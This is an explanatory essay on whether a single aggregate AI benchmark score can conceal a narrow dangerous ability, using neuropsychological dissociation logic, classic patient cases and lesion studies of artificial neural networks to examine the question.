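# What neuropsychological dissociations teach about measuring general capability in AI

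## The question: can one overall score hide a dangerous skill?

Researchers find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mainly by testing it. Because there are now so many tests, organisations that track the field often combine the results into one overall score, much as an intelligence test combines several subtests into one IQ. Neuropsychology, the study of how mental abilities depend on the brain, has long documented people whom a single score would describe badly. Some patients lose one ability and keep the others. Savants, people with a developmental condition or low general ability, have one skill far above their other abilities. Could a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) likewise have an ordinary overall score but also a dangerous ability, such as writing code to break into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon?

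### Benchmarks and overall scores

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems. Its set of tasks is fixed, which allows comparison between systems (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Some benchmarks consist of exam questions in law or chemistry, while others require the model to fix bugs in real software. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

Single benchmarks quickly become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that each one separates models only within a limited range of ability. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Strong recent models would all get nearly full marks on an easy benchmark such as WinoGrande. Different models are also tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores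 for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

An aggregate score, one number computed from many benchmark results, is meant to avoid both problems. The simplest is a plain average. A more elaborate one, the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks and accounts for their differing difficulty. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and intends it to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Such a score lets people compare models released years apart, plot a trend, and notice if the trend steepens. Noticing a steeper trend matters a good deal to people who worry that AI may begin to speed up its own development.

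Combining tests in this way makes most sense if they broadly agree about which models are better. The usual measure of agreement is correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, a model's score on one test determines its score on the other, and the two scores rise together. Near 0, one score does little to predict the other. Below 0, models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

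So a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too, but not always. For a typical pair of benchmarks, a model's rank on one accounts for only about half of the variation in rank on the other (0.73 squared is about 0.53). Epoch also warns that a wide spread of release dates raises these correlations, since a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will come out in the same order on almost any test.

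### What neuropsychologists study

Much of neuropsychology rests on studies of people with brain damage. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who understood speech but could say only the syllable "tan". Carl Wernicke later described patients who could speak but could not understand speech. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation, and they have often taken it as a sign that the two abilities depend on partly separate processes.

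In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could recall some major events from before the operation but could no longer form new memories of events. Patients with this sort of amnesia can often still hold a string of digits in mind for a few seconds, or learn to tie their shoes. Averaging all their memory tests would give a middling score that didn't show which abilities they had lost.

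Neuropsychologists have had a related worry about averages. No two patients have identical damage, so the mean of a mixed group may describe only some of its members, or none. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* gives this as one reason the field prefers single cases. An aggregate AI score averages over tests rather than people, but it has the same weakness, because the mean may not match the system's performance on any one test.

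The comparison with AI is imperfect because brain damage takes an ability away, whereas the worry about AI is an unexpectedly strong ability. Savants are a closer parallel in this respect.

### Two meanings of "general capability"

People who speak of a model's "general capability" may mean either of two things, and the argument about safety depends on which.

They may mean that the model performs well on average across many tasks. This is close to the everyday idea of general intelligence. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) traces that idea to an old definition, "the capacity of getting along well in all sorts of situations". One can calculate a model's average without looking at any other model.

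Or they may mean that abilities rise and fall together across individuals. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He explained this with a general factor, or g, a single statistical dimension behind the shared variation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that g describes a population and does not measure how general any one person or model is.

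Either can hold without the other. The table gives three imaginary models two different sets of scores on three imaginary tests.

| Set of scores | Model | Coding | Biology | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level, abilities do not rise together | A | 95 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| | B | 90 | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| | C | 85 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Low level, abilities rise together | A | 5 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
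| | B | 10 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| | C | 15 | 25 | 50 | 30 |

In the upper half, every model scores well on all three tests, yet each pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5. The model that is best at coding is the worst of the three at biology. In the lower half, every model scores poorly, but all the correlations are +1, so a model's coding score is enough to work out its other two scores.

The difference matters when someone wants to draw a conclusion about a skill that nobody has tested. An average summarises the tests already taken and, on its own, gives no reason to expect a particular result on a new one. Shared variation does give a reason, because if the skill has risen and fallen with the others in every model so far, an ordinary overall score is evidence that the skill is ordinary too. Anyone who uses an overall score as a safety check is therefore relying on abilities rising together.

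Correlations also don't show strengths and weaknesses that all the models share. The models in the lower half of the table are all far better at law than at coding, yet the correlations are still perfect.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also propose measuring generality, which they define as how reliably one agent solves all problems up to a given difficulty. They illustrate it with two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first looks more general because it scores something on every task, while the second fails two tasks outright. But sorting the individual problems by difficulty and subject shows that the first agent gets every problem in one subject wrong, while the second solves the easy problems consistently and fails only as they get harder. Even a full list of task scores can therefore mislead if the tasks divide up the subject matter in an unhelpful way.

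### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on an overall score runs as follows.

1. One ability can be far out of line with the rest.
2. An aggregate score barely registers such an ability.
3. Language models can have profiles as uneven as this.
4. Some dangerous abilities are narrow enough to be the one out of line.

Therefore an unremarkable overall score does not show that a model is safe.

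A middling overall score is not enough to show that a model is harmless, though most models with such scores probably are.

Neurological patients and savants provide strong evidence that one human ability can be much weaker or stronger than a person's other abilities. We need separate evidence to tell whether the same is true of artificial networks.

An overall score would barely reflect one unusual ability, mostly because of how averaging works. If a model's score on one of 41 tests jumps from 20 to 90, the plain average rises by 1.7 points, which few people would notice. If none of the tests measures the skill, the average does not change at all. The ECI is not a plain average, but Epoch cautions that highly specialised models may receive low scores on it despite being very capable in their own field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index also contains almost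 no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for cyber abilities.

Many writers call current AI systems "jagged", meaning that they do well on hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them this way and concludes that a single metric can hardly capture what they can do. It cites an evaluation in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* divides intelligence into ten broad abilities and also finds a "highly uneven" profile. It adds that models can use their strengths to compensate for their weaknesses, which makes them look more general than they are.

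All of this could be true of the models in the lower half of the table, where an overall score works well as a predictor. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks (2026)* reports a similar pattern. Across eight abilities, the systems had profiles of broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Language and general knowledge were among their strengths, and planning was among their weaknesses. An overall score can still predict well when every model shares the same jagged profile, so the argument needs a model whose profile differs from those of its peers.

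There is some evidence of such departures. When Ho and colleagues used their overall scale to predict individual benchmark results, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also write that a single number "of course" cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed otherwise for simplicity. However, these departures involve ordinary commercial skills and are not as extreme as a savant's.

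Cybersecurity shows how hard it is to tell whether dangerous abilities are narrow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch judged that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was clearly well ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, but was much less sure that it had advanced as far in finding weaknesses. So abilities that outsiders lump together as "hacking" may advance at different speeds. But Epoch compared the model with the past trend in cyber scores, not with the model's own general score, so the result cannot show that its cyber skill had diverged from its other abilities. An attacker also needs both abilities, and the more abilities a harmful act requires, the less likely one isolated ability is to be enough.

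### The opposing view

Suppose instead that one underlying ability drives performance on everything. A model could not be superb at writing exploits and mediocre elsewhere, because whatever improved its exploits would also have raised its scores in mathematics and law. Dangerous skills would improve along with general capability, so the overall score would give adequate warning of them.

There is evidence for this position. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* analysed the results of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI finds that its index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, though the lowest is 0.46. Some correlation is guaranteed because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

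The view is also practical, since general benchmarks cost less to run than thorough tests for dangerous abilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer whose models trail the leaders might act on it. The developer would set ceilings on general benchmark scores, based for example on the best models of early 2024, and treat scores below those ceilings as part of the case that a model poses no catastrophic risk. Under the template, a developer can sometimes even argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that others have already evaluated.

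METR does not rely on the general score alone. The model must also score low on inexpensive tests of biological, cyber and AI research skills, and its developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. The template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. These additions are sensible, and they are also what someone would add if they thought a general score might miss a narrow danger.

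Much of the disagreement is about why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations. There may be an underlying factor akin to IQ, or AI companies may simply work on many fields at once, for instance by buying training data for each, so that every new model improves in all of them for unconnected reasons. Both would produce the same high correlations, but the results would differ if a developer concentrated on one field and neglected the others. With a common factor, the other scores should rise too, whereas if the correlation reflects separate efforts, one skill can improve far more than the rest, which could not have been predicted from the past agreement between benchmarks.

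The opposing view can hold even if overall scores predict specific skills imperfectly, as long as the errors are small compared with the gap between a model's predicted score and the dangerous level. Suppose that a score of 80 on an exploit-writing test marks a dangerous level of skill, and that models rarely beat the prediction from their overall score by more than 15 points. A model with a predicted score of 30 is then very probably safe in this respect, but one with a predicted score of 70 may not be. An overall score could therefore be enough to clear a weak model but not one near the frontier. However, the 15-point margin comes from models trained in the usual way, so it may not hold even for a weak model if somebody has trained it specifically to write exploits.

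## Single and double dissociations, and what can be inferred from them

To work out whether a patient's test scores reflected one ability or several, neuropsychologists relied mainly on dissociations, in which a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea back to 1825, when the physician Bouillaud argued that two activities are separate if an injury can disrupt either one alone. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the first clear working definition in 1955 and explained why a single patient is not enough to show that two abilities are separate.

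### One task may simply be more fragile

Teuber started from the finding that damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. A patient with such damage might still be able to tell things apart by touch. Both abilities may nonetheless depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more easily impaired, and a larger injury might then have impaired both. So this patient's case would not show that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch.

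The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), connects this worry to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, published in 1930. Lashley damaged the rats' cortex and tested them in mazes. Losing more than 15% of the cortex, from any part of it, made rats much worse at a complex maze, while losing as much as 50% had no effect in a simpler one. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore do much worse in the complex maze but no worse in the simple one, which is a dissociation. Yet there is little reason to think that rats have separate brain systems for complex and simple mazes.

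Lashley also found specialised areas. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only when the damage was in the area striata. So a researcher who sees one task fail and another survive cannot tell from that alone whether the injury hit a specialised area or one task was just harder.

Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite problem. In his definition of a double dissociation, patient A performs normally on Task I but is impaired on Task II, while patient B, whose damage is elsewhere, shows the reverse. If sight were merely more fragile than touch, no injury should destroy touch and leave sight intact, so a patient with that pattern counts against the fragility explanation.

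A language model that scores 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another raises the same problem of interpretation as Lashley's rat. The second benchmark may simply be harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the gap reflects difficulty or distinct abilities.

### Two patients with opposite memory problems

The best-known double dissociation involves Henry Molaison, known during his lifetime as H.M. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes a follow-up 14 years after his operation. His IQ had been 104 just before surgery and was 118 in 1962, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures. On a memory scale he took at the same time, he scored 64, which Milner and her colleagues call "grossly abnormal". He also made no progress in 215 attempts at a maze with 28 choice points, which people of similar age and intelligence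 learn in fewer than 25. But he could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, which was a little low for someone of his intelligence, though better than before the operation.

Psychologists at the time could explain this easily. In the dominant theory of the 1960s, information passed from the senses into a short-term store and from there into long-term memory. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, calls this the "modal model" and identifies Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 version as the best known. The model is hierarchical, in that forming a long-term memory requires everything short-term memory requires, plus something further, which H.M. had lost. If the model is right, anyone with a badly damaged short-term store should also have trouble learning anything new, so no patient should have poor short-term memory but normal long-term learning.

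*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) then described K.F., a 28-year-old man who had fractured his skull in a motorbike accident eleven years earlier. K.F. could repeat two digits at best. When Warrington and Shallice read him four-digit strings, he repeated only one in 20 correctly. Yet he scored 14.5 on a test of learning pairs of words, where people in their twenties averaged 15.7 with a standard deviation of 2.8. He learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, against an average of nine for healthy people, and could still recall seven of the words two months later. Shallice later wrote that when Warrington first suggested K.F. had this pattern, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

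They took care to rule out simpler explanations. To check whether K.F. could take in speech fast enough, they read him lists of 20 digits, one per second, and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular digit. He caught all 20 targets and tapped wrongly once in 60 other digits. To check whether the problem was trouble speaking, they let him point to the digits on a card. In 40 attempts at strings of three or four digits, he did not get one completely right.

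K.F.'s case is therefore strong evidence that verbal information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that people use to repeat digits, but it does not show that the store is irrelevant to learning. Baddeley describes a later patient, P.V., who had a similar problem and learned pairs of words in her native Italian at a normal rate. When he and his colleagues gave her eight Russian words to learn, she had not learned any of them by the time every healthy volunteer had learned all eight. The short-term store seems to matter for learning when the sounds are new.

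Psychologists still disagree about what K.F.'s impairment was. Morey, Rhodes and Cowan (2019), in *Sensory-motor integration and brain lesions*, point out that he could often tell whether two strings were the same even when he could not repeat them. They suggest that he may have had trouble turning a heard sequence into a spoken one, with no damage to a special store. With strings of four digits, letters or words, K.F. judged 51 of 60 pairs correctly. Someone who remembered only two of the four items, and answered "same" unless he noticed a difference, would average 45. K.F. did only somewhat better than that, but well enough that their suggestion deserves to be taken seriously.

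Other patients have shown K.F.'s pattern. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) describes nine people who had trouble repeating digits, letters and words but could perceive, understand and produce words normally. A tenth patient was better at immediate repetition despite severe problems with words. The dispute over which part of K.F.'s brain was responsible also does not change the scores. H.M. could repeat far more digits than K.F., and K.F. could learn far more than H.M.

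### Resource artefacts

Even opposite patterns in two patients can be misleading. In 1988 Shallice described what he called resource artefacts, dissociations that arise because two tasks demand different amounts of one shared resource. The resource might be attention, for instance, or the amount of healthy tissue in one brain system.

Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary patients who differ only in how much of the resource they have lost. One has lost 25% and the other 70%. To put numbers on their scores, suppose that the Task I score always equals the percentage of the resource that is left. The Task II score stays at 100 until 30% of the resource is gone, then drops two points for each further percentage point lost.

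| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (healthy) | 100 | 100 |
| 75% (first patient) | 75 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 30% (second patient) | 30 | 20 |

Both tasks depend on a single resource, and their curves cross at 40%. The first patient does better on Task II than on Task I, and the second shows the reverse. On a bar chart this would look like a double dissociation, and someone who saw only the chart might wrongly conclude that the tasks depend on separate systems.

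The first patient, however, scores higher than the second on both tasks, by 75 to 30 and by 100 to 20. Whatever the shape of the curves, the first patient will never score lower than the second on either task, as long as neither curve falls as the resource increases.

### Why opposite rankings rule out a single scale

Davies, following Shallice, therefore distinguishes two comparisons. The first is between each patient's own scores on Tasks I and II, which is the comparison readers of the bar chart are likely to make. The second is between the two patients, first on Task I and then on Task II. A single resource can easily produce opposite results in the first comparison, but not in the second.

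Let *f* be the curve that gives the score on Task I for each amount of the resource, and *g* the curve for Task II. The proof assumes that both patients share these curves and that more of the resource never lowers a score.

1. Suppose patient A scores higher than patient B on Task I.
2. Then A must have more of the resource. If A had the same amount or less, *f* could not give A the higher score.
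3. Because A has more of the resource, *g* gives A a score on Task II that is at least as high as B's.
4. So if B in fact scores higher on Task II, one of the assumptions is false.

This inference does not depend on the shape of the curves relating the resource to performance, which can be straight, S-shaped or flat for most of their length. If the two patients really do rank in opposite orders on the two tasks, and more of the resource never lowers performance, then differences in the amount of a single resource cannot explain both sets of scores.

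The reversal must be larger than measurement error, but the usual definition of a double dissociation does not guarantee that. Suppose scores of 70 and above count as normal on both tasks. Patient A scores 71 on Task I and 40 on Task II, while patient B scores 69 and 95. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, and each patient's two scores are far apart. But on Task I the patients differ by only two points, and that gap might vanish on a retest. B would then be level with A on one task and far ahead on the other, as one would expect if B simply had more of a single resource.

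H.M. and K.F. differ by much more than that. H.M. could repeat six digits and K.F. at most two. On new learning, H.M. had an overall memory score of 64, while K.F. was within one standard deviation of average on a word-pair test from the Wechsler Memory Scale. These learning scores don't come from exactly the same test, but the differences are large and run in opposite directions, so it makes little sense to ask which man had the better memory overall.

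The assumption that more of a resource never hurts performance also needs checking, as H.M.'s case shows. Milner and colleagues compared him with K.M., a patient who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. K.M. made only one mistake when picking out, from a set of 25, the 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier, and H.M. did much worse. H.M. did better on a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changes from time to time. K.M. kept sorting by the old rule, and H.M. hardly ever did. But Milner and colleagues thought H.M.'s amnesia had probably helped him, because he quickly forgot a rule once it stopped working. If so, a better memory can lower a person's score on this test. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, since healthy people remember the old rule and still manage to switch. Even so, the proof applies to a pair of tests only if more of the relevant resource never lowers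 the score on either one.

### The same argument for two models

The proof also holds if we replace the patients with two language models, the tasks with two benchmarks, and the resource with general capability. Suppose that model X scores 70% on a test of exploit writing and 40% on a mathematics test, while model Y scores 50% and 65%. X leads by 20 percentage points on the first test, and Y leads by 25 on the second. If each test has 200 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores on a test is about five points, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

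No single number can rank X and Y correctly if a higher number is supposed to mean an equal or better score on both tests, because X scores higher on the exploit-writing test and Y scores higher on the mathematics test. Someone who looked only at mathematics would underestimate X's hacking ability.

The second factor may not be hacking skill, though. Perhaps Y has the skill but its developer trained it to refuse requests for exploits. Perhaps X had more time or better tools, or had seen some of the answers during training. Any of these could reverse the ranking, so an evaluator would have to repeat the tests under equal conditions, and deal with the refusals, before concluding that X has a separate talent for hacking.

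A reversal shows that one scale is not enough, but the absence of reversals does not prove the opposite. Models would also rank in the same order on every test if developers improved many unrelated skills at once, as Epoch AI suggests they may.

### How a single process can still produce a reversal

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, raised the more basic objection that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also rejected the assumption of selective influence on which the usual reasoning relies, which is roughly that an injury or an experimental condition affects only one process.

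Caution is an example of a single process that could do this. Two students might know exactly the same things, but one leaves a question blank when in doubt and the other guesses. The cautious student does better on an exam that takes off several marks for each wrong answer, while the bolder student does better on an exam with no penalty, because some guesses are right. The proof above doesn't cover this case, because more caution raises one score and lowers the other. Language models could also rank in opposite orders if one benchmark penalises wrong answers and another does not.

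Dunn and Kirsner therefore proposed a stricter criterion, which they called reversed association. It requires two findings. In one comparison, the scores on both tasks go up together. In another, one score goes up while the other goes down. Here is a made-up example with three people:

| Person | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 60 | 60 |
| R | 80 | 50 |

Q does better than P on both tasks, while R does better than Q on Task I and worse on Task II. Differences in caution alone could not produce this pattern. If caution always helps on one task and always hurts on the other, the two scores must move in opposite directions. If it always helps on both, the scores must move together. A single process can produce either result but not a mixture, unless one of the scores rises with the process up to some point and then falls.

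In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij work out which of the two criteria a researcher needs. If it is safe to assume that every relation in the model runs in the same direction, opposite rankings are enough to reject a single process. If some relations might run the other way, the researcher needs a reversed association. This stricter criterion is not hard to meet for H.M. and K.F. Each already does better than the other on one of the two measures, and a healthy adult who can repeat eight digits and has a normal memory for new events would beat H.M. on both.

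Kadlec and van Rooij also show that a reversed association can appear when the processes are not independent of each other, which Dunn and Kirsner had written was impossible. In their counterexample, one process has strength *p* and a second always has strength −*p*², so the first completely determines the second. The score on Task I is the sum of the two, *p* − *p*², and the score on Task II is *p*. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the Task I score rises from 0.16 to 0.25. As *p* rises further to 0.8, the Task I score falls back to 0.16, while the Task II score keeps rising. This is a reversed association, although neither process can change without the other. A researcher who finds the pattern may conclude that there is more than one process, but not that they vary independently.

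In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) reanalysed data from 37 papers that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning or two systems for learning categories. They used state-trace analysis, which plots scores on one task against scores on the other and tests whether all the points could lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. Many of the dissociations disappeared. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. The original researchers took the results as evidence for a fast, intuitive kind of thinking and a slower, reflective kind. But the averages that Stephens and colleagues plotted lay very close to a single rising curve.

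Many of these experiments had found only that some condition affected one task more than another, which is much weaker evidence than a reversal. Someone comparing AI models could easily make the same mistake. A single underlying improvement could raise a new model's score by 30 points on a cyber benchmark and only 5 on a mathematics benchmark if the mathematics benchmark was already close to its ceiling. The difference may then look like a specialised advance.

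### From test scores to separate modules

Neuropsychologists usually want to know how the mind is organised, not only whether one scale is enough. To infer how it is organised, they need further assumptions, and Davies lists three.

The first assumption is modularity, which means that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components, or modules, that each contribute to overall performance. If the mind had no such components, a dissociation could not reveal them.

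The second assumption is subtractivity, which holds that an injury can damage or remove components but cannot add new ones, and that the undamaged components carry on much as before. Patients often find ways around their problems. Davies argues that this need not break the assumption, because a patient may be using intact components in a new way. Such adaptation still makes the results harder to interpret, and K.F. had eleven years to adapt before Warrington and Shallice published their report on him.

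The third assumption, universality, is that all healthy people have the same basic mental architecture, although they may differ in how well each part works. Without it, one could not combine the cases of H.M. and K.F. into an argument about memory in general, because the two men's memories might have been organised differently before their brains were damaged.

Universality is the most doubtful of the three for comparisons between language models. Two companies may train models of different designs on different data, so models with the same general capability, if there is such a thing, might score differently on a test of exploit writing. A critic could then attribute a reversal between the two models to different curves relating general capability to test scores, rather than to a second ability. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because if a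 model writes exploits better than its general capability would lead people to expect, its overall score is misleading under either explanation.

Even if all three assumptions hold, a double dissociation does not prove that two tasks depend on separate modules. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that this conclusion does not follow logically, although Teuber had called a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies gives several alternatives. The two tasks may share most of their components, or even all of them. Suppose that both tasks use modules M1 and M2, but Task I depends heavily on M1 and Task II on M2. Partial damage to M1 will then mostly affect Task I, and partial damage to M2 will mostly affect Task II, even though both tasks use both modules.

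A double dissociation can occur without separate modules. In Shallice's example, one patient can see things 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not 15 degrees from it, and another patient has the opposite problem. The two form a double dissociation, but the brain does not have one system for seeing at 9 degrees and another for seeing at 15. In computer simulations, random damage to a single artificial network can also produce double dissociations.

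Some critics conclude that double dissociations show very little. Davies replies that these critics are holding neuropsychology to a standard that no science meets, because evidence never logically entails a theory that explains it. In his view, neuropsychologists infer the best of the available explanations, and a double dissociation can make one explanation more probable than another without excluding all the rest.

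He sets this out with Bayes' theorem. The odds in favour of two systems after seeing a double dissociation equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the double dissociation if there are two systems divided by its probability if there is only one. Suppose the prior odds in favour of two systems are 1 to 4, and a double dissociation is ten times as likely with two systems as with one. The odds then become 10 to 4. If they had started at 1 to 50, they would rise only to 1 to 5. Two researchers can therefore agree about what a pair of patients did and how strongly it supports two systems, but still disagree about whether there are two.

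Teuber's definition of a double dissociation required the two patients to have injuries in different parts of the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they were more interested in the mind's components than in their location in the brain. Davies argues that they should not ignore location, since a double dissociation may be stronger evidence when the injuries are in different places. H.M. and K.F. meet Teuber's stricter definition. H.M. had lost tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, and K.F.'s worst injury was further back, on the left side, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet.

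## Do dissociations require separate modules? Lesions in artificial networks

Researchers can choose where to damage an artificial network and repeat the damage to see whether it has the same effect, which neuropsychologists cannot do with a patient's injury. Researchers also know how the network is built, so they can check whether a double dissociation requires separate modules.

### How to damage a network

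An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it, and each unit adds up the signals that reach it. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones.

The simplest way to lesion a network is to set some of its weights to zero, which cuts those connections. Researchers can also silence whole units, shrink every weight by the same factor, or add random noise to the weights. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, recommends matching the damage to the illness. Removing a group of neighbouring units or connections resembles a stroke, while disturbing all the weights is closer to Alzheimer's disease.

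Researchers can also copy a trained network and damage each copy differently. The copies serve as simulated patients that, unlike real patients, were identical before they were damaged.

### A reading network that lost concrete or abstract words

Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so we cannot rank them on a single scale of reading ability. One natural explanation is that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

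In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that a network without such modules could produce the same pair of deficits. He used a model from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) that had learned to read 40 words. Thirty-two units representing a word's letters sent signals through 10 intermediate, or "hidden", units to 98 units representing features of the word's meaning. Another 10 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back. When the letters produced only roughly the right meaning, this loop brought it closer to the exact one.

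Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. The network mostly lost abstract words when Plaut cut connections between the letters and the hidden units, and mostly lost concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units. According to Bullinaria, this happened because words with many features rely more on the clean-up loop, while words with few features rely more on the direct route from the letters. The network used both routes for both kinds of word, so neither route was a module for concrete or abstract words.

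The location of the damage also did not determine which words were impaired. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either route could produce either deficit, although one deficit was more common.

### The same test in a flatter network

Plaut's network still had several layers, which might have come to perform different functions. Malharin and colleagues therefore built a network with as little structure as they could. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 units for features of meaning, and every meaning unit connected to every other. It had no hidden units or clean-up units.

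They trained ten versions of this network, each from different random starting weights, on 80 words and stopped when the network was equally accurate on concrete and abstract words. They then made ten copies of each version, which gave them 100 simulated patients. In each copy they removed randomly chosen connections, from 10% to 80% in steps of ten percentage points, and measured how far the meaning the network produced was from the correct one. They damaged the connections from letters to meaning in one set of simulations and the connections among the meaning units in another.

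Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt performance on abstract words more than on concrete words. But at every level of damage, some networks did worse on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation without modules.

They compared each network's errors on the two kinds of word and required only that some networks do worse on one kind and some on the other, which is not a very demanding test. They also report that none of the networks deviated greatly from the rest, so these deficits were probably far less lopsided than PW's.

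Damage to the connections among the meaning units, by contrast, impaired concrete words more than abstract ones in all but a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Malharin and colleagues had not expected this, and tentatively suggest that these connections had come to specialise in keeping concrete words apart, since concrete words share many features and are easy to confuse. The way they measured errors may also have contributed. A network that switched on no features would be further from the correct meaning of a concrete word than from that of an abstract one, because the concrete word has more features to miss.

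If their explanation is right, even a network with hardly any built-in structure can develop a partial division of labour during training. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "double dissociation without modularity" suggests. Random damage to one set of connections can produce opposite deficits, but the network as a whole was not uniform.

### The tails of a bell curve

Juola and Plunkett (1998) argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that if enough patients have random injuries, a few will show striking dissociations by luck.

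Their network had 200 hidden units and learned 3,226 word forms. It was trained to form English past tenses and plurals, such as "houses" from "house" and "mice" from "mouse". They lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time damaging a random 3% of its original connections. All the simulated patients therefore had the same "brain" before the injury and the same amount of damage after it.

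Juola and Plunkett expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score. The scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, while a few did very little and a few did a great deal. The scores on irregular nouns formed a similar curve. The two sets of scores were only loosely correlated, so some lesions spared the verbs and ruined the nouns, while others did the reverse.

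If the gap between the two scores follows a normal curve, one or two of the 1,065 lesions should fall more than three standard deviations above the mean, and one or two more than three below it. A neurologist who sees hundreds of ordinary patients and publishes only the odd ones will report cases like these, and readers will not know how many unremarkable patients there were.

The small number of irregular nouns may exaggerate the effect. There were 26, and the undamaged network got 20 right, so each word gained or lost moved the score by five percentage points.

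Chance determined which connections the lesion removed, but the test result was repeatable. If Juola and Plunkett had given one of the extreme networks the same words again, it would have produced the same answers. A network in the tail of the curve really is bad at one kind of word and good at the other, even though no module has failed.

Comparisons of AI models have a similar selection problem. Someone who searches hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks for the most lopsided pair of scores is bound to find a large difference. Testing the same models on fresh questions would show whether that difference was more than luck in the choice of questions.

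### Do these dissociations survive in larger networks?

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that large enough networks without modules can produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria later explained why, using networks that learned both regular and irregular items.

Training a network on one regular item also improves its performance on similar regular items. When a reading network is trained on "dint", the changes to its weights also improve its reading of "tint", while training on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" slightly worse. Networks therefore learn regular items sooner and more securely than irregular ones. Damage undoes learning in roughly the reverse order, so the irregular items fail first. Bullinaria and Chater found much the same pattern whether they removed units, removed connections, shrank the weights or added noise. A damaged network might lose its irregular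 words and keep its regular ones, but not the other way round.

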